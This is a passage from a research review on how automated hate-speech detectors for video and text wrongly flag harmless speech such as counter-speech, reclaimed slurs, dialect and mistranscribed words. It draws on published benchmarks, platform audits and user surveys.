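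MultiHateGNN, the detector that Yue and colleagues built, looks for the most incriminating part of a video. It cuts the video into segments and takes a frame, the sound and the transcript from each. It links these pieces when they are simultaneous, adjacent in time or similar in content, and a graph neural network updates its representation of each piece using the pieces linked to it. The detector groups the segments into longer stretches, gives each stretch *i* a weight α according to its importance, and adds up their features *f*:

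video representation = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + α_K f_K

A classifier then labels the whole video. In one example, only one of ten stretches was hateful, and it received a weight of 0.52.

Yue and colleagues designed the detector this way because they assume that any amount of hateful content makes a video hateful. This assumption helps catch a slur buried in a long talk, but it fails when a video quotes hateful speech. In the student's 40-second reply, the detector could give most of the weight to the six seconds of the politician's speech. Huang, Liao and colleagues also designed *SAGE*, their 2026 detector, to stop harmless material from obscuring brief hateful cues. In counter-speech, however, the surrounding material makes the video permissible.

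The third detector needs no training on labelled videos. Yang, Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-Stage Adversarial Reasoning*, give an existing multimodal model 16 frames and the transcript, and prompt it in four stages:

1. Describe the content without interpreting it.
2. Assume that the video is hateful, and give the evidence, reasoning and a confidence score.
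3. Assume that it is not hateful and do the same, considering satire, artistic use and personal disputes that do not target a group.
4. Weigh the two cases and decide.

The MARS method was designed to favour precision over recall because its developers consider false positives worse for a platform than false negatives.

*CLARA* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its system cuts a video wherever a speaker finishes an utterance, so that each clip holds a complete statement. It encodes each clip's sound, frames, transcript and on-screen text, and a router passes the result to three of eight expert networks. The system is trained to give short and long stretches of the same video similar representations, which ties each remark to its context. A separate multimodal model describes the whole video and explains whether it is hateful. A final network processes the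 clips in order, along with this explanation, and classifies the video. This design can in principle recognise an insult followed by an answer, though the published scores do not measure how often it does.

### The false flags behind the scores

Precision and recall for the hateful class are enough to work out the number of false flags:

correct flags = recall × number of hateful videos

false flags = correct flags × (1 − precision) / precision

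With GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, MARS had 61.9% precision and 96.9% recall on HateMM. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives this table.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Hateful (431)** | 418 | 13 |
| **Harmless (652)** | 257 | 395 |

The system was 75% accurate but flagged 39% of the harmless videos. The same calculation for other detectors gives the results below. The MoRE figures come from a new run by Yang, Zhang and Fu, and a "plain question" asks the model only whether the video is hateful.

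| Detector on HateMM | Hateful videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues' best (2023) | 327 of 431 | 114 of 652 | 74% | 17% |
| MoRE | 317 of 431 | 79 of 652 | 80% | 12% |
| MultiHateGNN | 325 of 431 | 82 of 652 | 80% | 13% |
| CLARA | 357 of 427 | 59 of 638 | 86% | 9% |
| Llama 4, plain question | 393 of 431 | 287 of 652 | 58% | 44% |
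| Llama 4, MARS | 351 of 431 | 161 of 652 | 69% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 422 of 431 | 333 of 652 | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini, MARS | 418 of 431 | 257 of 652 | 62% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain question | 425 of 431 | 398 of 652 | 52% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MARS | 417 of 431 | 286 of 652 | 59% | 44% |

The detectors trained on this collection flagged far fewer harmless videos than the general models did, but they also missed many more hateful videos. MARS removed 112 of Gemini's false flags and about eight of its correct ones. For Llama 4, it removed 126 false flags and 42 correct ones. Simply telling Gemini to think step by step raised its false flags from 398 to about 428. These general models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures do not measure what the best models can do now.

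It is less clear why MARS helps. In a test with another model, Qwen2.5, removing the two opposing arguments lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 74.6%, a smaller difference than the variation of about two points between folds. Removing the neutral description lowered it more, to 72.9%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the model describe the video before judging it.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of detector, so a claim that a model "over-flags" is incomplete without the prompt. Rehman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 401 videos. When they asked for a yes-or-no verdict, it flagged every video, including the 201 harmless ones. When they offered three labels (harmless, implicit hate or explicit hate), it flagged only 22 of the harmless videos but missed most of the hate, correctly labelling three of the 106 implicit cases and ten of the 94 explicit ones.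 On HateMM transcripts, GPT-4o, a later model, had a recall of 86% in a test by Yue and colleagues and 13% in one by Rehman and colleagues.

CLARA's results need an extra step because Zhang and colleagues report precision and recall averaged over the two classes. The averaged recall and the accuracy give two equations, where *s* is the share of hateful videos:

averaged recall = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

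accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Solving them for each collection gives these approximate figures. For MultiHateClip, "hateful" includes videos that are merely offensive. The last column is the accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

| Collection | CLARA's accuracy | Hateful videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Precision | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
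| HateMM | 88% | 84% | 9% | 86% | 60% |
| MultiHateClip, Chinese | 78% | 57% | 12% | 70% | 67% |
| MultiHateClip, English | 76% | 61% | 16% | 65% | 67% |
| DeHate | 74% | 42% | 12% | 62% | 68% |

CLARA did worst on DeHate, the only one of these collections that includes TikTok videos. It missed more than half of the hateful videos, flagged about 540 of the 4,568 harmless ones, and was only about five points more accurate than a program that flags nothing. Its 88% on HateMM, close to the 91% estimated for a typical student, is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other material. In the same comparison, CLARA still beat MoRE and every other detector tested on all four collections.

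Some published scores are hard to accept as they stand. Yue and colleagues report 78% accuracy, 80% precision and 77% recall for MultiHateGNN on the English half of MultiHateClip. These figures are consistent with each other only if about half of the test videos were hateful or offensive, but only a third of the videos in the collection are, so the figures can't give a reliable count of false flags. Rehman and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy for their detector on HateMM, almost ten points higher than CLARA scored a year later. They tested it on a single set of about 210 videos, and the result needs to be repeated on other splits before it can count as the best.

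### What sound, picture and text contribute

Researchers measure what each type of input contributes by removing it, retraining the detector and comparing the scores. When Das and colleagues removed one input from their detector, performance fell by only 2–3%. Removing inputs lowered CLARA's performance much more.

| Version of CLARA | HateMM | MultiHateClip, Chinese | MultiHateClip, English | DeHate |
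|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 87.9% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| Without sound | 75.1% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 66.2% |
| Without picture | 74.3% | 70.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Without text | 71.2% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 66.8% |

Removing text lowered accuracy the most on three collections, while removing the picture lowered it the most on DeHate. On DeHate, all three versions with an input removed were less accurate than a program that never flags anything. Accuracy scores don't show whether the missing input led to more false flags or more missed hate.

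The three-label test by Rehman and colleagues does allow that distinction. The counts below were calculated from their precision and recall figures, with either hate label counted as a flag.

| Inputs | Hateful videos flagged (of 200) | Harmless videos flagged (of 201) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, sound and picture | 155 | 21 |
| Sound and picture | 160 | 26 |
| Text and sound | 151 | 27 |
| Text and picture | 141 | 64 |

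Without sound, the detector flagged three times as many harmless videos, even though it still had a transcript of the speech. This may be because tone of voice helps it recognize harmless videos. However, the detector made only 22 false flags with text alone and 28 with the picture alone, so it is odd that combining the two produced 64. The version that used both may have trained badly.

Sound is also the least reliable input when used alone. On the same test, a sound-only version flagged 44 harmless videos, about twice as many as the text-only version. On HateMM, a sound-only detector flagged about 31% of the harmless videos, compared with 21% for one that used transcripts and 19% for one that used frames. Das and colleagues found that their sound detector worked best on hateful videos with shouting or aggression. An angry reply to a racist may sound much like the racist and differ only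 in its words.

### When only part of a video is hateful

Most collections give each video a single label, so detectors are trained to treat the harmless parts of a hateful video as examples of hate. *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the footage is harmless in two collections, using passages that annotators had marked. In HateMM, the average hateful video lasts 2.56 minutes and contains 1.71 minutes of hate, so a third of the footage is harmless. In the English half of MultiHateClip, about 17% of the footage in hateful videos is harmless.

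The harmless segments of HateMM's hateful videos closely resemble the hateful segments. A person appeared in 65.2% of the harmless segments and 65.8% of the hateful ones. The hateful segments were somewhat louder, but the two hardly differed on another acoustic measure, which reflects how noisy a sound is. Some offensive words occurred in both. A detector trained on whole-video labels may therefore learn to treat a speaker's room, voice or introductory chat as signs of hate, and then flag harmless videos that share them.

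Yang, Chen and colleagues cut the hateful videos into hateful and harmless segments and repeated the tests. On HateMM, accuracy rose from 79.8% with whole-video labels to 98.7% with trimmed segments, and precision rose from 73.9% to 99.2%. Such a large gain calls for caution because the 790 hateful segments came from only 431 videos. If segments from the same video are in both the training and test sets, the detector can recognise the speaker instead of the hate. When the team trained a detector on trimmed segments and tested it on whole videos, the form users upload, accuracy fell to 68.4% and recall to 39%.

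HateClipSeg suggests that precise labels leave much of the problem unsolved. Wang, Wang and Lee trained a multimodal model on its segments, giving it one frame and the transcript of each. Accuracy was 69.6% and precision 68.0%, and the published scores imply that the model flagged about 28% of the harmless segments. In this dataset, harmless and offensive segments often come from the same video, so recognising the speaker doesn't help much. A nine-second segment may also be too short to show whether someone is stating an opinion or quoting one.

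They also tested how well a detector could find where offensive passages begin and end. They measured the overlap between each marked passage and the annotators' passage by dividing the time the two share by the total time they cover. When they required an overlap of at least 70%, only 23% of the passages the combined detector marked were correct; when they required at least 30%, 45% were. A wrong boundary is a smaller error than a false accusation, since the marked passage may still contain hate. But a platform that wanted to cut only the hateful seconds from a video would often cut the wrong ones.

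Newer work tries to locate hate without detailed labels. *Towards Training-free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models* (Sun, Jiao and Fu, 2026) uses language models to score every frame for hate based on the image, speech, on-screen text, music and the context of the video. Moderators can use these scores to go straight to the suspicious moment.

### From the collection to the platform

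Hateful videos make up a third to a half of most of these collections but a tiny fraction of ordinary uploads. If only 0.2% of videos were hateful, as in the earlier invented example, and CLARA still flagged 9% of harmless videos, its precision would fall from 86% to about 2%.

The false-positive rate would probably be lower on a real platform. The harmless videos in HateMM all turned up in a search for slurs on a site that hosts many extremists, and ordinary uploads such as cooking clips and dances would be much easier to clear. The collections may therefore exaggerate the false-positive rate as well as the precision. Correcting for both would require a labelled random sample of a platform's uploads.

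Difficult harmless videos are useful for studying counter-speech, but the collections don't label which videos contain it. HateMM seems to include some, since *MM-HSD* (2025) reproduces a harmless example from it about an event to combat antisemitism. Without labels, however, the overall false-positive rate can't be used to work out how often detectors flag counter-speech. Some researchers also remove the most ambiguous cases. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly from HateMM and MultiHateClip, keeps only items on which annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but may discard the deadpan parodies and in-group jokes that moderators find hardest to judge.

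Reclaimed slurs are another problem because the right label can depend on who is speaking. Das and colleagues recorded which groups the hateful videos attacked but left out personal information about the uploaders. This protects people's privacy, but it means nobody can use the collection to check whether a detector flags Black or gay creators more often than others for the same words.

The collections also shrink over time, because many researchers share links to videos that later disappear. Zhang and colleagues could use 296 of the 338 hateful or offensive videos in the English half of MultiHateClip, and 607 of the 662 harmless ones. Scores from different years may therefore be based on somewhat different sets of videos.

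A detector may also behave differently on a collection it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained CLARA separately for each collection, so its four scores do not test this. General models provide some evidence because they receive the same instructions for every collection. When asked a plain question, GPT-5 mini caught 98% of the hateful videos in HateMM and flagged 51% of the harmless ones. On the Chinese half of MultiHateClip, with the prompt still in English, it caught 45% of the hateful videos and flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. The two collections differ in language, platform and labelling rules, so the test cannot show which of these caused the difference.

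Wang, Wang and Lee ran a more direct test while building HateClipSeg, though they did not present it as one. They trained a multimodal model on MultiHateClip, ran it on 4,745 new videos found by searching for slurs, and kept the 435 that it labelled hateful. Their annotators then judged 194 of those hateful, 186 offensive in some other way and 55 normal. Precision was therefore 87% if any offensive video counts as a correct flag, but 45% if only hateful videos do. Nobody labelled the 4,310 videos that the model rejected, so its recall and false-positive rate on the new videos are unknown.

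## Controlled tests of which harmless speech gets flagged

The collections in the previous section give the share of harmless videos that a detector flags, but rarely show whose videos they are. Researchers can find this out with controlled tests, in which they change one feature of a message, such as the group it names, its dialect or the purpose of a slur, keep the rest as similar as they can, and see whether the flag changes. If a filter clears "Being straight is great" and flags "Being gay is great", changing "straight" to "gay" caused the flag.

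Almost all of these tests use written text, so they apply most directly to captions, comments, on-screen text and transcripts, and much less to faces, gestures and voices.

### The first tests, 2018 to 2021

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early research. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a group's name can become a false sign of toxicity if it appears too often in abusive training examples, and they proposed measuring the effect with artificial sentences.

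Two studies in 2019 found a similar penalty for African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues found bias against the dialect in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. These comparisons used different tweets for each dialect, so subject matter or swearing may account for some of the gap. Sap and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with human annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. Because the wording was the same, part of the bias came from how the annotators had read the tweets.

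HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021, varies the purpose of a sentence. For example, it contrasts the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you" with "We fought hard for queer rights". They ran it on two research models and two commercial services. All four flagged between roughly 60% and 82% of the harmless sentences that contained reclaimed slurs, and the commercial services did worst. Yet all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

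### How a harmless word becomes evidence of hate

Sabadin and colleagues attribute that contrast to the training data. People often swear for emphasis, so the data include many harmless examples of swearing but few of slurs. The classifier therefore learns to treat a slur as hate speech regardless of how it is used.

The names of groups can be just as lopsided. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, searched HateXplain, a collection of short posts, for such names. Of the sentences with words like "Muslim" or "Islam", 97% carried a hate label, as did 89% of those with words like "Jew" or "Jewish". Suppose a classifier learns from a collection that is half hateful, and 97% of the sentences with a certain word are hateful. The word is then about 32 times as common in hateful sentences as in harmless ones (97 / 3). A simple classifier that treats each word as separate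 evidence multiplies the odds of hate by that ratio:

odds with the word = odds without it × 32

If the rest of the sentence suggests a 1% chance of hate, or odds of 1 to 99, the word raises the chance to about 24%. A second word of the same kind raises it to 91%, even though the sentence contains nothing hateful. Modern classifiers process words together, which should reduce the effect, but the audits below found that it persists.

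Labels can also be wrong. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels would flag more Black speakers and miss more of the abuse aimed at them. More examples labelled by the same annotators would not fix this.

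### An audit of Twitch's live filter

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a moderation tool in everyday use on the live-streaming site Twitch. Viewers there comment in a text chat, and AutoMod holds suspicious comments until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them.

The team opened streams that no outsider could see. One automated account posted comments, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's decisions and the category it gave for each. The main test used more than 107,000 English comments from four collections, with all the filters for discrimination at their strictest setting. Across this test and smaller experiments, the team sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch banned the automated accounts so often that the team had to create 30.

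| Collection | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so a flagged comment was no more likely to be hateful than an unflagged one. Swearing explains much of this. Nearly 73% of the harmless comments it flagged contained profanity, while about 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained none. The 9% for SBIC may be too high, because the team counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. Some of the "harmless" posts had therefore offended at least one annotator.

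Shukla and colleagues then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed and changed only the name of the group, replacing it with a slur. AutoMod caught every one. To test harmless speech, they chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model write ten sentences for each that used the phrase to educate, encourage or show affection. Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one. One of them was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". Because the team picked phrases likely to cause trouble, these rates do not apply to everything that minorities write on Twitch. They do show that a plainly friendly context rarely kept a sentence with one of those phrases from being flagged.

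The surrounding conversation also made no difference to AutoMod, which blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the team posted them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

Disguising a sensitive word was much more effective at avoiding flags than using it with good intentions. Putting a full stop inside the word cut the flagging rate from 100% to 20%. People who mean harm have a reason to do this, but someone who uses the word sincerely will usually spell it normally.

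The audit breaks down missed hate by group but doesn't do the same for false flags. With only the relevant filter on, AutoMod caught 10.6% of hate against disabled people, 12.3% of hate based on race, ethnicity or religion, 17.5% of hate based on sexuality or gender, and 19.0% of misogyny. In a separate comparison with every filter on, it caught hate against Black people more often than hate against most other groups, partly because Twitch blocks one notorious slur before AutoMod runs. That block would also stop messages from Black users who use the word among themselves.

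### Five commercial services

Many websites rent their moderation software. Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Google Jigsaw's Perspective. They sent more than five million queries, drawn from about 50,000 items in Civil Comments, 14,000 in HateXplain, 33,000 in SBIC and 7,800 in ToxiGen. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the false-positive rate and the second is the share of hateful items missed.

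| Service | Civil Comments (longer comments) | HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | SBIC (stereotypes) | ToxiGen (implicit hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
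| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

One figure looks wrong. OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hate there and not 33.2%.

Each service's false-positive rate varies with the collection it is tested on. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless items in one collection and 42.3% in another. Thresholds account for some of the differences between services. Google's service flagged freely and missed little explicit hate, while Perspective, on ToxiGen, flagged sparingly and missed much of the hate. Hartmann and colleagues also found that most services ranked items better than their accuracy suggested, so a customer who chose the threshold carefully could expect fewer errors. Most of the companies gave little or no guidance on how to choose it.

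The services flagged harmless speech about Black and LGBTQ people especially often. The most extreme result came from Google's service, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Such comparisons have a weakness, because the sentences about one group may simply be harder to judge than those about another. The team therefore ran a word-swap test. It replaced 34 terms for minorities with the matching term for a majority, in 25,738 artificial sentences and 9,190 based on real posts, and calculated

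difference = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

A negative result means that the sentence scored as more hateful with the minority term. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, a difference of −0.06. The penalty was largest for LGBTQ terms, and the difference for the word "gay" averaged −0.24. With a gap of that size and a threshold of 0.5, a service would clear a sentence about straight people that scored 0.35 but flag the same sentence about gay people, which would score 0.59. Amazon's service penalised Muslim and Jewish terms most, and OpenAI's showed the least bias overall.

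Terms for Asian and Latino people often scored lower than "white", and "Black" raised scores only slightly. Naming the group therefore explains little of the high false-positive rate for speech about Black people. Reclaimed slurs and dialect are more likely causes, though the audit did not measure how much each contributed.

Two team members also examined 928 false flags for their probable cause. Pooling the published shares across the five services gives the following results.

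| Probable cause | Share of false flags |
|---|---|
| Describes a hateful or political subject without endorsing hate | 18% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 17% |
| Counter-speech | 8% |
| Reclaimed slur or harmless word that resembles one | 6% |
| Dialect | 5% |
| Hateful after all, in the readers' view | 7% |

The rest included swearing, other uses of slurs, abuse of unprotected targets and cases that the readers could not explain. These figures are shares of all false flags, so they do not show how likely each kind of harmless post is to be flagged. If, for example, counter-speech makes up 1% of harmless posts and 8% of false flags, a counter-speech post is about eight times as likely to be flagged as the average harmless post.

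### Language models as moderators

Large language models can consider a whole sentence and follow a written rule, which should help with these cases. Shukla and colleagues gave seven open models Twitch's guidelines and 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. The models caught 72–86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. The published scores imply that the models also wrongly flagged roughly 20–35% of the harmless comments, compared with about 17% for AutoMod.

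Sabadin and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2026, using HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They tested a keyword list, an older toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to screen what people type into chatbots. For each language, they used about 900 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and negated insults, and about 140 hateful ones without slurs or swearing. In languages other than English and Arabic, they tested the guard models on a sample of the harmless sentences. Each cell gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed.

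| Language | Keyword list | Older classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 52% / 40% | 50% / 33% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

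In English and German, the larger Qwen3Guard model made fewer false flags and missed less hate than the smaller one. In Arabic and Hindi, it made fewer false flags but missed more hate. It could barely distinguish hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones, so its false-positive rate for Hindi, the lowest of any language, does not show that it served Hindi speakers best.

The small Qwen3Guard still flagged 64–66% of counter-speech in ten of the languages, and 52% of the harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs. These sentences are designed to be hard, and native speakers sometimes disagree with the official labels. In French, annotators called 55% of the "harmless" ones hateful. The guard models were also built for a different task. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds its own moderation systems, and the paper argues for judging behaviour instead of vocabulary.

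The most detailed test of reclaimed slurs comes from Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*. They tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay men and women respectively. At least five annotators from the targeted community reviewed each post, and overall they judged that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way.

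The systems agreed poorly with the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women and negative for nearly every system on the slur against Black people. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were right more often than a program that labeled every post reclaimed, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, another tool for screening chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed post.

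The annotators assumed the author belonged to the group when they answered, but a platform seldom knows whether that is true. Far more capable models have since replaced the 2024 general models in this audit, but even the newer ones cannot tell whether an author belongs to the group if the post gives no clue.

Adding definitions to the prompt improved four of the six systems that accept instructions but made the other two worse. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points on average for reclaimed posts. It also fell by 6 points for real abuse, so the instruction that helped people using reclaimed language also left targets of abuse less protected.

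Other recent work suggests that newer models still treat dialects differently. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compared statements with the same meaning in standard American English, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Keeping the meaning the same makes this a better-controlled comparison than the tweet studies of 2019. However, the adjectives concerned housing and the models did no moderation, so the experiment cannot show whether the association is strong enough to change whether a statement gets flagged.

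A language model may also refuse to judge an offensive post, and a platform must then decide whether to treat the refusal as a flag. Chance and Chang cite a 2025 test on antisemitic content by Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, in which including a written policy in the prompt reduced refusals. If a platform holds every refused post, refusals on harmless posts add to its false positives, so the kinds of harmless speech that trigger refusals matter as much as the number of refusals.

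### Misheard words

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) cites further studies that found gaps by gender and accent. Transcription has improved since then, but the English average that Ye and colleagues reported for a TikTok model does not show how error rates vary by accent.

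Some transcription errors turn innocent words into offensive ones. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) transcribed about 7,000 videos from children's YouTube channels with Google's and Amazon's systems. "Crab" became "crap", and "strong and brave" became "strong and rape". In 2,405 *Sesame Street* videos, they counted 122 highly inappropriate words in Amazon's transcripts and two in Google's, so the risk depends heavily on which system a platform uses. They did not test dialects or pass the transcripts to a moderation system.

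A hypothetical case shows how a transcription error could lead to a false positive. A woman films a raccoon in her garden and says, "This little raccoon raids my bins every night." She speaks quickly, and the transcript includes only the last syllable of "raccoon," which is also a racist slur for Black people.

1. A keyword list finds the slur. A text model then considers the surrounding words, but a sentence about someone who raids bins every night makes the slur look more like an attack. The model gives it a score of 0.95.
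2. The picture model finds an animal and a dustbin, and gives a score of 0.05, but a system that acts on the highest score still flags the clip. A multimodal model that receives the frames with the transcript has a chance to connect the word to the raccoon.
3. A moderator who plays the clip with sound will probably clear it. One who checks only the transcript may confirm the flag, and the woman receives a strike for a word she never said.

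Creators whose speech is transcribed less accurately are more likely to have a false slur appear in their transcripts. Suppose that one in 50 errors on the word "raccoon" produces the slur, and that a creator says the word 200 times in a year. The chance of at least one false slur is about 53% at an error rate of 19%, and about 75% at 35%. The "one in 50" is a guess, and today's error rates are lower.

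A system can also process the sound itself. Bell and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this on 1,954 English and Spanish clips. They compared four detectors of toxicity, which includes hate speech, swearing and threats. ETOX is a word list, and Detoxify is a neural network trained on text. MuTox, a neural network trained on both text and speech, counted as two detectors because the team ran it once with the recording and once with only the transcript.

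The version of MuTox that used audio had a low false-positive rate, which was even lower for clips that mentioned a gender, religion, ethnicity or other group. The version that used only transcripts had a higher rate, which rose further when a clip mentioned a group. The audio version flagged no harmless clips that mentioned Muslims. However, both versions flagged harmless clips about Black people more often than harmless clips that mentioned no group, and flagged those about white people more often still.

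Sound cannot explain all of this, because Detoxify, which receives only text, also had a low false-positive rate that fell when clips mentioned groups. MuTox with sound had the worst F1 of the four, so it may have made fewer false flags partly because it flagged fewer clips overall. Still, the comparison between its two versions is evidence that a detector trained on speech relies more on the names of groups without the recording.

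The team also corrected the transcripts by hand, since 21% contained mistakes. Overall performance improved slightly, but the false-positive rate for clips that mentioned groups barely changed, so in this collection the classifier caused most of that bias and transcription errors caused very little. This does not rule out the raccoon case, because Bell and colleagues measured bias against the groups that speakers mentioned and did not compare speakers with different accents.

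### From text to video

The findings on identity words and reclaimed slurs apply most easily to short videos. A system that scores a video's title, on-screen text or transcript separately receives much the same input as the text services in these audits, so it can make the same mistakes if it uses a similar model. These tests can't establish how often that would happen on TikTok or Instagram, because none of them examined those companies' own models.

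The effect of dialect is harder to predict. Tweets in African American English often show the dialect in their spelling. A transcript may standardize that spelling, which would remove some of the cues that misled earlier classifiers, but the grammar is more likely to remain. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that grammatical features most strongly triggered their preference for writing standard English. A Black creator's transcript might therefore still contain grammar that models treat differently, as well as speech-recognition errors.

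Analyzing a video's images as well as its words could reduce the errors or add new ones. A multimodal model might allow a reclaimed slur because the speaker appears to belong to the group it targets. That would help some creators, but sexuality, religion and many disabilities are not visible, and people can misjudge ethnicity from a face. A gay man whom the model classified as straight would not benefit, and a hostile speaker who appeared to belong to the group might avoid being flagged.

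Researchers could record people from different groups reading the same script in the same room, and compare which recordings get flagged. They could test quoted abuse similarly, by giving a system the same six seconds of a politician's speech alone, with applause, and with a rebuttal before or after it. None of the experiments above does this. Twitch runs separate tools on the picture and sound of its streams, but Shukla and colleagues tested only the chat.

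## Surveys, interviews and cases from activists and minority creators

Controlled tests show which sentences a filter flags, but not how often real people lose posts or how the loss affects them. Several research teams have asked users directly. Their studies cover removals on TikTok itself, which most outside experiments can't examine, but they rely on users' memories and on users' own judgment that the platform was wrong.

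### Who says they have lost posts

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. It recruited extra members of racial minorities, LGBTQ people and conservatives, and asked whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% said they had lost content and 12% said they had lost an account.

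| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white | 16% |
| White | No significant difference from Black | 10% |

After adjusting for age, income, education and the other characteristics, Haimson and colleagues found that Black respondents' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white respondents. Their odds of losing content were 1.4 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 2.06, so chance could explain that difference. The team summarises its results as more content and account removals for all three groups, but for Black users the evidence is stronger for account removals than for content removals.

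These are rates per person, and the team did not adjust for how often people post. Suppose sites wrongly remove 0.3% of everyone's posts. Then 26% of people who post 100 times a year would lose at least one post, compared with 46% of people who post 205 times. A roughly twofold difference in posting frequency could therefore explain the whole gap between cisgender and transgender respondents, even if the sites treated every post alike.

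The wording of the question also covered correct removals. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed answers from 207 people who were Black, transgender or conservative and had lost a post or an account. Two researchers sorted the participants' descriptions of what had happened and compared them with the sites' rules as far as the detail allowed. One man said that Facebook had banned him for 30 days for writing that he hated LGBT people, which he called "just truth". He would have answered yes in the first survey, as would someone who had lost a post condemning racism.

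The groups differed more clearly in the kinds of posts they lost than in how often they lost them. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with two of the other 107. Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants had lost posts that were labelled "adult" but seemed to follow the rules, compared with nine of the other 141. Conservatives more often described losing posts that made false claims about Covid-19, and 14 of the 70 had lost posts that the researchers judged to be clear misinformation. Only three of the 207 participants described losing a post because they had used a slur about themselves.

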